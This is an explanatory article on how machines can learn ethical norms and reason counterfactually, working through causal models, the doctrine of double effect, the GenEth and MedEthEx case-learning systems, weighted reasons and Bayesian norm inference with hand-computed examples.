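# How machines can learn ethical norms and reason about what would have happened otherwise

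## What is a machine being asked to do when it learns a norm or imagines acting otherwise?

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with programs that make moral decisions. An ordinary decision-making program picks the option that best serves a given set of objectives. Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, considers a decision moral when it must also take into account other people's objectives, preferences and constraints. Such a program needs the rules by which people judge conduct. It also needs a way to work out what its actions cause, and sometimes what would have happened had it acted differently.

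The owners of a robot that carries medicine to nursing home residents might want it to knock before entering a room and not to harm anyone. The robot can follow the first rule by checking whether it has knocked. To follow the second, it must compare what happens to a resident with what would have happened if it had acted differently, and no sensor records what would have happened.

### Norms

A norm is a rule that forbids, requires or permits a behaviour in given circumstances. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) writes a norm as a status attached to a behaviour and a context. For example, Imp(Yelling, InLibrary) means that yelling in a library is impermissible, and Imp(EnterRoom, NotKnocked) means that entering a room without knocking is impermissible.

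Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies duty and permission, usually defines the other statuses in terms of obligation. If O(p) means "it is obligatory that p", then p is forbidden when O(not p) holds and permitted when it does not. In the standard system nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so everything obligatory is also permitted. Logicians call what is neither obligatory nor forbidden "optional". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) notes that obligation differs from necessity because whatever is necessary is true, but people break obligations. A program that watches people therefore cannot infer the norms from their behaviour alone.

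Real norms are messier than this scheme. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, observe that English speakers distinguish what is "frowned upon" from what is "forbidden", and they propose a scale on which 0 stands for prohibited, 0.5 for optional and 1 for prescribed. An agent that cannot satisfy two norms at once can then break the weaker one. They also count a rule as a community's norm only if enough members follow it and enough demand that others follow it. By this test, queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands that others do it.

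This test identifies the norms a community has, which may not be the ones it ought to have. Olson distinguishes the two as descriptive and prescriptive ethics. A program that perfectly learned the norms of a slave-holding town would still be wrong about whether slavery is moral.

A norm is also much narrower than a moral theory, which in Slavkovik's account explains what makes an action right or a thing good. Under utilitarianism, for example, the right action is the one that leads to the greatest net well-being for everyone. In principle the theory covers every choice the robot faces, but to derive the knocking rule from it, the robot would have to estimate how much each resident values privacy and how much harm a few seconds' delay would do. The norm "Do not enter a resident's room without knocking" covers one situation and needs almost no calculation. Most everyday norms are local in this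 way. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions apply in scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named were specific to the scene.

### What a program can learn a norm from

The evidence comes in four main forms, and each has a gap.

- **Judged cases** are situations that people have already labelled as right or wrong. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, divide them by who did the labelling, experts or the general public, and the two groups may not agree.
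- **Observed behaviour** shows what people do. It shows prohibitions badly, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible. It also mixes norms with desires: on a hot beach, as Malle and colleagues remark, people both queue for ice cream and eat it, and only the queuing is a norm.
- **Rewards** are scores or signs of approval and disapproval that follow an action. People rarely praise anyone for standing in line, so approval carries little information about required behaviour. Disapproval carries more, but somebody has to break the norm first, and few nursing homes would want a robot to find out by trial and error.
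- **Text** includes explicit instructions as well as the much larger body of writing in which people discuss conduct. Instructions are the most direct evidence of the four, yet they always leave something out. "Knock before you enter" omits the case in which the room is on fire.

A machine can conform to a norm without containing any statement of it. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguishes four levels of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, like a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a situation and can work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting "from ethics, not merely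 according to ethics". Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The middle two levels matter most for the nursing home. A robot whose door-opening routine always begins with a knock is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that stores one rule about knocking and another about fires, and computes which takes priority when there is smoke in the corridor, is an explicit one. Moor allows that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree, and Slavkovik adds that an observer needs access to the program to tell which kind a robot is. The difference still has practical consequences. Malle and colleagues object that a system that has only learned to behave like the people around it cannot report what the norm is or recognise that two norms conflict.

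### Hypothetical and counterfactual questions

At ten in the evening the robot arrives with a painkiller and finds the resident asleep. If it woke her, would she get through the night without pain? Answering that takes hypothetical reasoning, which means predicting what would follow from an action not yet taken. Suppose the robot lets her sleep, and at three in the morning she is in pain. A nurse asks whether the resident would have avoided the pain if the robot had woken her. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something in the past been different, given what did happen. The nurse knows that the resident was in pain that night, which is evidence the robot lacked at ten o'clock.

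A structural causal model makes the difference exact. It is a set of variables together with equations that say how each variable is fixed by its causes and by background conditions (whatever the model leaves unexplained). Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a short introduction to the theory, which he developed from the equation systems of mid-century econometrics. Three variables are enough here, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

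- W: the robot wakes the resident.
- T: she takes the tablet.
- Y: she is in pain during the night.

The equation for W is W = V, where V is a background condition representing whatever settled the robot's choice. The equation for T is T = W, since she takes the tablet if someone wakes her and cannot take it in her sleep. Y depends on T and on a second background condition, U, which is the kind of night it is. Suppose there are three kinds of night, with invented probabilities, and that U is independent of V.

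| Kind of night (U) | Probability beforehand | Pain if not woken | Pain if woken | Probability once she has been in pain without being woken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.6 | no | no | 0 |
| Treatable | 0.3 | yes | no | 0.75 |
| Resistant | 0.1 | yes | yes | 0.25 |

The first four columns are enough to answer the hypothetical question. If the robot wakes her, she avoids pain on quiet and treatable nights, a probability of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If it lets her sleep, the probability is 0.6.

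Pearl writes the counterfactual as Yₓ(u), meaning the value Y would have taken in background situation u had the variable X been x. Computing it takes three steps.

1. **Abduction** infers the background conditions that explain the observed facts. The facts are W = 0 and Y = 1. They rule out a quiet night, and the remaining probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1. Dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.75 for a treatable night and 0.25 for a resistant one.
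2. **Intervention**, which Pearl calls "action", sets a variable by hand and cuts it off from its usual causes. Here the program deletes W = V, writes W = 1 in its place, and leaves the other equations alone.
3. **Prediction** runs the altered model forward. W = 1 gives T = 1, and with the tablet taken she is in pain only if the night is resistant.

In symbols, P(Y₁ = 0 | W = 0, Y = 1) = 0.75, where the subscript means that W has been set to 1. Before the event, waking her gave a 90% chance of a night without pain. Afterwards, the chance that waking her would have spared her is 75%, because her pain makes it more likely that her illness was of the stubborn kind. If she had slept through comfortably, abduction would have left only the quiet night as a possibility, and waking her would have made no difference to her pain.

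Without the second step, which cuts W off from its causes, the equations would contradict each other, since the observed W = 0 clashes with the supposed W = 1. The step also guards against a common mistake. If the night staff send the robot to wake only residents who look unwell, the home's records could show more pain among residents who were woken than among those who slept, and a program that merely compared the two groups would conclude that waking people hurts them. Once W is set by hand, the staff's reasons for choosing a resident no longer affect it, and only the effect of waking remains.

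Abduction makes the counterfactual harder than the hypothetical. *What is a counterfactual*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a game of chance, where saying how the game would have gone under another move requires knowing whether the die would have landed the same way. The robot's model likewise has to carry the same night over from the real case to the imagined one. No experiment can check the result directly, because nobody can run one resident's night twice. Pearl notes the same limit for patients and their treatments. A trial with many residents could estimate the 90% and the 60%, but the 75% depends on the equations being right.

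On an older philosophical account, associated with David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its "if" clause is true. A well-known difficulty is that "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started" seems true, yet a world in which he pressed it and nothing happened, because somebody had disconnected the switch, is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Pearl's account changes only what is needed to get the button pressed and leaves the wiring as it was. This is a considerable advantage for a programmer, because it replaces a judgement about overall similarity with a definite operation on a list of equations.

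### Means and side effects

Some moral principles depend on how a harm is caused. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) gives the standard illustration. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Foot compares this case with that of a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. The numbers are the same, but most people are appalled by the idea that the judge should do it. In the later version that became standard, a bystander can save the five either by turning a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. Many people find turning the switch permissible,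 and many find pushing someone impermissible.

Under the Doctrine of Double Effect, harm may be permissible as a side effect of pursuing a good end but not as the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a traditional formulation with four conditions: the action must be good or indifferent in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. Turning the switch arguably meets all four. Pushing the bystander fails the third condition because the collision with his body stops the trolley.

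If the side track had been empty, turning the switch would still have saved the five people, but if there had been nobody to push, the trolley would have killed them. Researchers have built logic programs that apply this kind of counterfactual test. These programs are sets of if-then rules from which a computer derives what is true.

The doctrine is disputed, and a machine that embodied it would be open to the same disputes. Foot once found the arguments for it conclusive, but she changed her mind and came to think that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. On this view, the driver should injure as few people as possible because he must injure someone whichever way he steers, while the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others. The doctrine also faces the problem of closeness, which is that it is hard to say exactly where a means ends and its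 side effects begin. Foot imagines cave explorers who dynamite a fat man stuck in the only exit and then plead that they wanted only to blow him out of the way, not to kill him. Nobody would accept the plea. Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Encyclopedia also reports, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. This makes it harder to teach a program the difference between intended results and side effects from human descriptions of cases, because the descriptions may already reflect a moral judgment.

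### Why the norm against harm needs a counterfactual

Suppose the nursing home robot leaves the resident asleep on two nights, and she wakes in pain both times. The home's records for the two nights are identical: W = 0, T = 0, Y = 1. But the first night was treatable and the second resistant, so the robot's decision led to avoidable pain on the first night and made no difference on the second, when the tablet would not have worked. Under the norm "do not harm residents", the robot did badly only on the first night, and no rule based only on what actually happened can distinguish the two.

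*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) generalises this point by showing that any definition of harm based only on the actual facts must violate basic intuitions in some cases. It also shows that standard learning algorithms that cannot reason counterfactually are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their operating conditions. The paper's own definition, built on causal models, lets a program measure harm and weigh it against benefit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes counterfactual accounts of harm, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, from causal accounts, on which the decision must be a cause of the harm. A causal account still requires a causal model, because the program has to establish what caused what.

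Learning norms in turn depends on counterfactual reasoning. Someone who waits in line for ice cream could have had it sooner by walking to the front. Giving up that advantage suggests that a norm, not a desire, keeps the person in line. To draw this inference, a program would have to work out what the person wanted and compare the action taken with the alternatives. In 2019, Malle and colleagues found no algorithm that could do this.

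## How can a machine learn a moral rule from judged cases?

In judged cases, somebody has already said which action was right, so a program does not have to guess what the people it watches wanted or gave up. Inductive logic programming is a method for finding rules that extend those verdicts to situations nobody has judged. A trainer supplies positive examples, which the rules must cover (class as true), and negative examples, which they must not cover. The program then searches for if-then rules that get every example right. People can read the resulting rules, and the method can work with a handful of examples, which helps when experts have to think through each dilemma.

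Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built several systems that use this method. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the most general one, a program that questions ethicists about a type of dilemma and turns their answers into a principle.

### A dilemma as a row of numbers

GenEth treats a dilemma as a choice between two actions. A feature is anything about an action that matters morally, such as harm or respect for someone's autonomy, and each feature gives rise to a duty to minimise or maximise it. An ethicist grades how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, using whole numbers, usually from -2 to 2. For each duty, the program subtracts the worse action's grade from the better action's, and these differences make up the case.

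The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control away from its driver. Each action is graded on five duties, in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control is graded (1, 1, -1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone is graded (1, -1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist says the car should take control, so the case is recorded as the first set of grades minus the second, which is (0, 2, -2, 0, 0). Taking control is better by 2 for lane-keeping and worse by 2 for autonomy, and the ethicist has judged that lane-keeping matters more in this case.

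Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and produces a negative example, (0, -2, 2, 0, 0), which the principle must not cover. Each verdict therefore yields one positive and one negative example.

| Case | Situation | Better action | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, -2, 0, 0) |
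| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, -2, 2) |
| 4 | The driver brakes for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | Take control | (1, 0, -2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, -2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | A person is ahead, the driver cannot change lanes and has not braked | Take control | (0, 0, -2, 0, 2) |

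### Raising the bounds

A GenEth principle is a set of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a lower bound on the difference between two actions for each duty, and one action is preferable to the other if the differences meet every bound in at least one clause. Learning starts with a single clause that has the lowest possible bounds, so it covers every positive and negative example. The program raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative examples. If the clause no longer covers a positive example, the program adds another clause with the lowest bounds and raises them until it covers a missed positive example but no negative ones.

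Case 1 involves only the first three duties, whose differences can range from -2 to 2, so the first clause is (-2, -2, -2). The negative example is (0, 0, -2). Raising the autonomy bound to -1 excludes it, so the first principle is that the better action may be worse for autonomy by at most 1.

Case 2 breaks that principle in two ways. The clause does not cover Case 2, because the better action is worse for autonomy by 2, and it wrongly covers the negative example (0, -2, 2), which meets the bound. Raising the lane bound to -1 excludes the negative example. To cover Case 2, the program adds a second clause and raises its lane bound to 1. A bound of 0 would also cover the negative version of Case 1, which has a lane difference of 0. The principle now has one clause requiring at least -1 for both lane and autonomy, and another requiring at least 1 for lane.

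Case 3 introduces speed and harm, but the principle already gives the right verdict, so the clauses do not change. Case 4's negative example, (-1, 0, 2, 0, -4), satisfies the clause about lane and autonomy, so this clause gains a bound of -3 on harm. Case 4 also needs a new clause, which requires a collision difference of at least 1.

After all six cases the principle has five clauses, with Δ standing for the difference in a duty:

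- Lane clause: Δlane ≥ 1
- Collision clause: Δcollision ≥ 1
- Harm clause: Δharm ≥ 1
- Speed clause: Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ -1
- Autonomy clause: Δlane, Δautonomy, Δspeed and Δharm are all ≥ -1

The autonomy clause covers Case 1, the lane clause Case 2, the harm clause Cases 3 and 6, the collision clause Case 4 and the speed clause Case 5. The condition on harm in the speed clause comes from the hospital run. Without that condition, the principle would have the car take over from a driver speeding to save a passenger. Since the program can trace each clause to the cases behind it, the program can explain a decision by citing the clause that settled the decision and the verdicts that produced that clause.

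### Agreement with ethicists

The Andersons put 28 dilemmas to five ethicists and compared their answers with the program's. The dilemmas came from four areas: assisted driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and deciding whether to press a patient who refuses treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers (88%), and no majority of them disagreed with it on any question.

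That figure somewhat overstates the method's success. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions were training cases. The learning procedure guarantees that the principle reproduces the training verdicts, so agreement on those questions shows that ethicists share one another's views, but not that the program can handle new cases. Only two of the eight driving questions were new, and both were mild variations on the training cases: slight speeding, and a hay bale without the vehicle behind.

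### A pair of actions with two verdicts

The clauses decide any pair of actions by arithmetic, so they are easy to try on a harder pair that isn't from the Andersons. Suppose the car is already driving itself when a pedestrian steps out. It can stay in its lane and hit him, or swerve into an empty lane. Staying scores 1 for lane-keeping and -2 for harm, swerving scores -1 for lane-keeping and 2 for harm, and the other duties come out equal. The danger to the pedestrian counts under harm and not under collision, as it does for the person ahead in Case 6. Subtracting the scores for swerving from those for staying gives (0, 2, 0, 0, -4).

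The lane difference is 2, so the lane clause makes staying preferable. Reversing the pair gives (0, -2, 0, 0, 4), so the harm clause makes swerving preferable. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson intend a principle to sort actions into ranked groups of equally good actions. On that reading, staying and swerving are tied, and the car may run the pedestrian over.

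All six verdicts were correct, and the principle fits them. But lane-keeping never competed with harm in those cases, so none of them made the program raise the harm bound in the lane clause. The bound stayed at its minimum, as if no amount of harm could outweigh lane-keeping.

Entering the pedestrian case with the verdict "swerve" would turn (0, 2, 0, 0, -4) into a negative example. The only way to exclude it without losing Case 2 is to raise the harm bound, so the lane clause would become Δlane ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ -3. This would deal only with the gravest harm. If the harm difference were -2, perhaps because the pedestrian would be less badly hurt, both verdicts would still hold. Another case with a harm difference of -1 would raise the bound to 0 and close the gap. The collision clause has the same defect, since it lets the car protect its bumper at a pedestrian's expense, and it would need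 its own cases. Five duties can conflict in ten different pairs, and conflicts can also involve three or more duties at once.

The Andersons call verdicts on untested cases provisional. An earlier paper on the system, *GENETH*, works through the simplest version of the problem. With one duty and a bound of -1, two actions with the same score each count as preferable to the other. The program fixes this by treating such ties as negative examples and raising the bound to 1. It also prompts its user for combinations of duties that the principle does not yet include. The system's safety therefore depends on ethicists thinking of the right conflicts before the car encounters them.

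Precedents in case law can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two precedents, one decided for the plaintiff and one for the defendant, and a new case that combines the facts of both. Each precedent applies, and they require opposite outcomes. Unlike the cases behind the car's two verdicts, these precedents were already inconsistent with each other. Lawyers can also consider which court decided a precedent and when, and the paper's logic represents both, whereas GenEth's clauses have no order of priority.

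### Why fixed weights fail, and a way to bring weights back

An earlier system, MedEthEx, shows why giving each duty a weight and adding up the results can fail, even though it might seem simpler. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built it to advise health workers when a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties are to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy.

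In one training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept the refusal, and the differences are (-4, -4, 3). In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer. The worker should try again, and the differences are (2, 2, -2).

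Let h, g and a be positive weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The first verdict requires 3a to be greater than 4h + 4g. The second requires 2h + 2g to be greater than 2a, so 4h + 4g must be greater than 4a. Together they require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible. No set of positive weights gives both verdicts, though both are reasonable.

MedEthEx learned clauses of the same kind as GenEth's from four of the 18 cases that its scales allow. Its principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient stands either to suffer some harm or to lose a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues admit that some of what their clauses cover is "speculative", because the program assumes that the clauses can safely cover a region of possible cases until a negative example is found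 there.

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit brought back weights in a richer form. They give weights to reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action. Other facts can change a reason's weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it.

In their example, you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is looking on. The promise is a reason to eat it yourself (weight 2), and so is your own pleasure (2). Your niece's hunger is a reason to give it to her (3), and so is her pleasure (2), but she stole a toy earlier, which counts against giving it to her (3). Eating scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving scores 3 + 2 - 3 = 2, so you should eat the cake. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts that reason and removes its weight, and you learn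 that your niece regrets the theft, which reduces the theft's weight from 3 to 1. Eating now scores 2 and giving scores 3 + 2 - 1 = 4, so you should give her the cake, although none of the original facts has changed.

The program learns the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. It keeps ten candidate lists of weights, scores each by how many training verdicts it reproduces, mixes parts of the better lists, and occasionally changes a weight at random. It repeats this process for 100 generations. Alcaraz and colleagues trained the program on 200 artificial cases and tested it on 300 more. It got about 90% of the new cases right with 50 considerations, and above 80% with 100. Accuracy remained above 90% even when the researchers gave each training verdict a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one. GenEth cannot use such contradictory data until someone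 removes the contradictions.

The researchers suspected that the learned weights explained only part of the program's accuracy, so they gave every consideration the same weight of 2.5. The program still got between 62% and 73% of cases right, depending on the formula for combining weights. Learning the weights added another 22 to 28 percentage points. Most of the accuracy came from the diagram of which fact bears on which action, which the researchers supplied. The noise in their test was also random, so errors tended to cancel out. The experiment does not cover real experts who share a prejudice and therefore err in the same direction. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies reasons to agents that learn from rewards as they act.

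### Rules with exceptions

*Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) questions the Andersons' use of grades from -2 to 2, because it is hard to say what makes a violation of autonomy a 1 and not a 2. The paper proposes doing without grades. Its program learns from plain facts, and the rules it learns can contain exceptions. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which "not X" means roughly "there is no reason to believe X".

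In a customer service example, an employee answers a question about a product by praising it as environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. An expert marks the remark as unethical. The program receives three such remarks as positive examples and two acceptable ones as negative examples, along with background facts about which remarks use a sensitive slogan and which are relevant. The learning algorithm, XHAIL, first works out which conclusions would account for the examples, in this case that the three remarks are unethical. It then lists every permitted fact about each of those remarks as a condition for its conclusion. Finally, it replaces the particular remarks with a variable and deletes as many conditions as it can while still classifying every example correctly. In under two seconds, it produced the rule that a remark is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and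 is not relevant.

This is a sensible rule, but the five examples do not establish it. All three bad remarks are both sensitive and irrelevant, and both good ones are neither. A rule against all sensitive remarks would fit equally well, as would a rule against all irrelevant ones. Since XHAIL is biased towards rules with fewer conditions, it is not obvious why it kept both. A rule against all sensitive remarks would stop an employee from truthfully answering a customer who asked whether the product was environmentally friendly. One example of a sensitive but relevant remark, marked as acceptable, would exclude that rule.

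The program learned from two more scenarios that it is unethical to disparage a competitor, even truthfully, and to give one client information about another unless the recipient is authorised. The second rule is a default with an exception. If the program finds no record of authorisation, it assumes the recipient is not authorised, and a new fact can reverse the conclusion without changing the rule. Dyoub and colleagues report that XHAIL slows down badly as examples accumulate and has to relearn everything from the full set whenever somebody adds a case.

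### Learning from cases without a general rule

Some researchers doubt that moral knowledge fits into general rules at all. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, points out that an abstract principle such as "engineers shall hold public safety paramount" does not specify which facts make it apply. When experts explain their decisions, however, they link principles to particular facts, and a collection of these links can substitute for a definition. McLaren's program, SIROCCO, uses links from a large set of professional ethics cases to find the principles and past cases relevant to a new one. It did better than both a version of itself without the links and a program that searched the full text. SIROCCO retrieves this material for a person to use and does not decide the case itself.

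Marcello Guarini instead trained a neural network to give verdicts without stating any principle. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, the network classifies acts of killing and of letting someone die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences. It can learn patterns that nobody has put into words. But it stores what it learns as numerical connection strengths, so an ethicist cannot read them and spot a missing condition, as one can with the car's lane clause.

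### Who chooses the features?

All these systems leave a good deal to people.

| System | What the program works out | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| GenEth (Anderson and Anderson) | Clauses and their lower bounds | Features, grades for both actions, verdicts |
| Answer-set rules (Dyoub and colleagues) | The conditions of each rule | Background facts, a list of permitted conditions, verdicts |
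| Weighted reasons (Alcaraz and colleagues) | The weights | The diagram of reasons and modifiers, verdicts |
| SIROCCO (McLaren) | Which principles and past cases are relevant | Experts' links between principles and facts |
| Guarini's neural network | A verdict on each act | Motives and consequences of each act, verdicts |

The choice of features matters most, because a machine cannot learn to weigh a consideration that the case descriptions leave out. GenEth can detect when a feature is missing. In the earlier paper, Anderson and Anderson describe a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and must decide whether to notify an overseer when something goes wrong. If a patient refuses a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, the ethicist says not to notify. If she does not respond to the reminder, the ethicist says to notify. The two cases are identical under the features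 entered so far, so the program reports a contradiction and prompts the ethicist to explain the difference. The ethicist answers that the second case involves no interaction with the patient, and "interaction" is added to the list of features. In another contradiction, the cases differed in degree, and a wider scale for benefit resolved it.

The program adds a feature to its list only when somebody enters two cases that contradict each other, so a feature that never causes a contradiction in training is left out, however important it may be. The program also cannot judge whether a proposed feature is morally relevant. If an ethicist explained a difference in treatment by the patient's ethnicity, that would resolve the contradiction as well as a relevant feature would.

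Since 2025, researchers have begun giving part of this work to language models. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) groups moral scenarios into contexts and prompts a model to propose features that the scenarios in one group share and the others lack. Each feature is a yes-or-no statement, such as "Consent expressed by the victim". The model then checks every scenario for every feature, and a simple statistical procedure learns a readable weight for each feature. The model proposes features without access to the moral verdicts, so the features are less likely to contain the answer.

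*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that language models identify morally relevant facts and weigh them at least as well as human experts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) finds that they pick out largely the same features when irrelevant details of a case change. Their verdicts may be less stable. The first paper cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%. If so, it would make sense to have a model propose the features and leave the verdicts to a rule that people can inspect. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) tests something close to the first step by asking models to name up to five relevant features of a story and divide 100 points of importance among them.

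Research on legal rules has gone further, partly because courts publish so many judged cases. In *RLJP* (2025), a language model extracts the decisive factors from similar precedents and writes them as rules in first-order logic, which a later stage revises by comparing cases that are easy to confuse. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) provides 5,121 sets of related cases for training and testing models on this task, plus 216 sets as a separate test, and uses another language model to judge whether the induced rules match the reference rules. *XAI-LAW* (2026) stays closer to the older tradition by using logic programming to model, explain and learn legal decisions. Legal rules are easier to learn than moral ones, however, because precedents often rest on a statute that settles which facts count, and no such statute underlies ethical judgments learned from large collections of ordinary text.

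A logic solver can check part of a model's work. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model reads four classic books for dilemmas and writes each one in formal logic as a situation and two competing duties. The solver then confirms that the agent could fulfil either duty alone but not both. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed. Passing shows that the duties conflict as the model wrote them, but not that a thoughtful reader would see those duties in the story.

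Even a good list of considerations is not a rule until it specifies how to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, study methods that condense thousands of choices between two answers into a short list of principles in plain English. They applied the same principles in two ways, once with a language model as judge and once by majority vote among the principles, and the two procedures agreed on only 73% of choices. Such a list doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. GenEth's format does, because meeting any one clause is enough, so an ethicist can find the mistake in the lane clause with a few subtractions.

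## How can a machine infer a community's norms by watching it?

Unlike GenEth, which is trained by an ethicist who gives a verdict on every case, a machine new to a nursing home or a foreign city gets few verdicts. It sees what people do and occasionally sees someone told off. To infer a norm, it has to notice when people pass up something they want, such as getting ice cream sooner by jumping the queue.

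*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) suggests that people infer norms by attributing one another's behaviour partly to individual desires and partly to constraints that everyone in the setting shares. One resident who walks round a lawn may like the longer walk. But if every resident walks round it, including those in a hurry, a shared rule is a better explanation than a coincidence of tastes.

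*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents a program that reasons this way. The program uses Bayesian inference, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability (the prior), then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts what happens. The updated probability is called the posterior.

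### Norms as hidden rules in a game

A Markov game is a standard model of several agents acting in a shared world. At each step every agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and each agent receives a reward that represents its own desires. In a norm-augmented Markov game, each agent also has a probability for every candidate norm and pays a cost for breaking norms. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 1 if the history breaks the norm and 0 if it does not. The agent's reward for a step then becomes

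R′ = R − the sum, over all candidate norms, of (probability of the norm) × (penalty for breaking it) × (1 if broken, 0 if not).

An agent that gives a norm a probability of 0.5 and a cost of 4 therefore treats a breach as costing 2.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write the norms as logical rules. A prohibition consists of an action and a condition that makes the action wrong, as in "do not move to a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory". An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. They generated 68 candidate rules by combining conditions and thresholds. The learner can only choose from this list, so, like GenEth, it depends on people to supply the right vocabulary.

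To test a norm against an action, the learner treats the other agent as a planner that seeks rewards and mostly complies with norms. For each available action it computes a value, Q, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that action onwards, minus the penalty for any breach. It then assumes that the agent follows a Boltzmann rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^Q. Actions with a higher Q are more likely, but the agent sometimes picks a worse one.

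The learner also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain. This is false whenever several newcomers are watching one another, but it saves the learner from working out what each agent thinks the norms are.

### One update by hand

Suppose that a shortcut across the lawn has a value of 2 to anyone who takes it, and the detour round the edge has a value of 0. There may be a norm against the shortcut, and breaking it would subtract 4 from that value. The prior probability that the norm exists is 0.05, the figure Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used. The other numbers are invented.

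Without the norm, the probability of a detour is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 1 / 8.39, or about 0.12. With the norm, the shortcut is worth 2 − 4 = −2, and the probability of a detour is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 1 / 1.135, or about 0.88. When somebody takes the detour, Bayes' rule gives

(0.05 × 0.88) / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12) ≈ 0.28.

This posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. After a second detour the probability is about 0.74, and after a third it is about 0.96. The learner in the experiments adopts a norm when its probability reaches 0.95, so three detours are enough. If the fourth person takes the shortcut, the probability drops back to 0.74, because one breach cancels one detour in this example.

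How quickly the learner infers a norm depends on how much people are assumed to mind breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set the penalty for breaking a prohibition to 1. At that value, the same learner would need to see eight detours, because people who mind so little would often take the shortcut even if the norm existed.

Suppose instead that there is no norm but the lawn is waterlogged, which makes the shortcut worse by 4 for everybody. People take the detour with a probability of 0.88, just as they would under the norm. A learner whose model leaves out the water makes the same calculation as before and wrongly assigns the norm a probability of 0.96. If its model included the water, the norm would raise the probability of each detour only from 0.88 to 0.998, and three detours would raise the probability it assigns to the norm only from 0.05 to 0.07.

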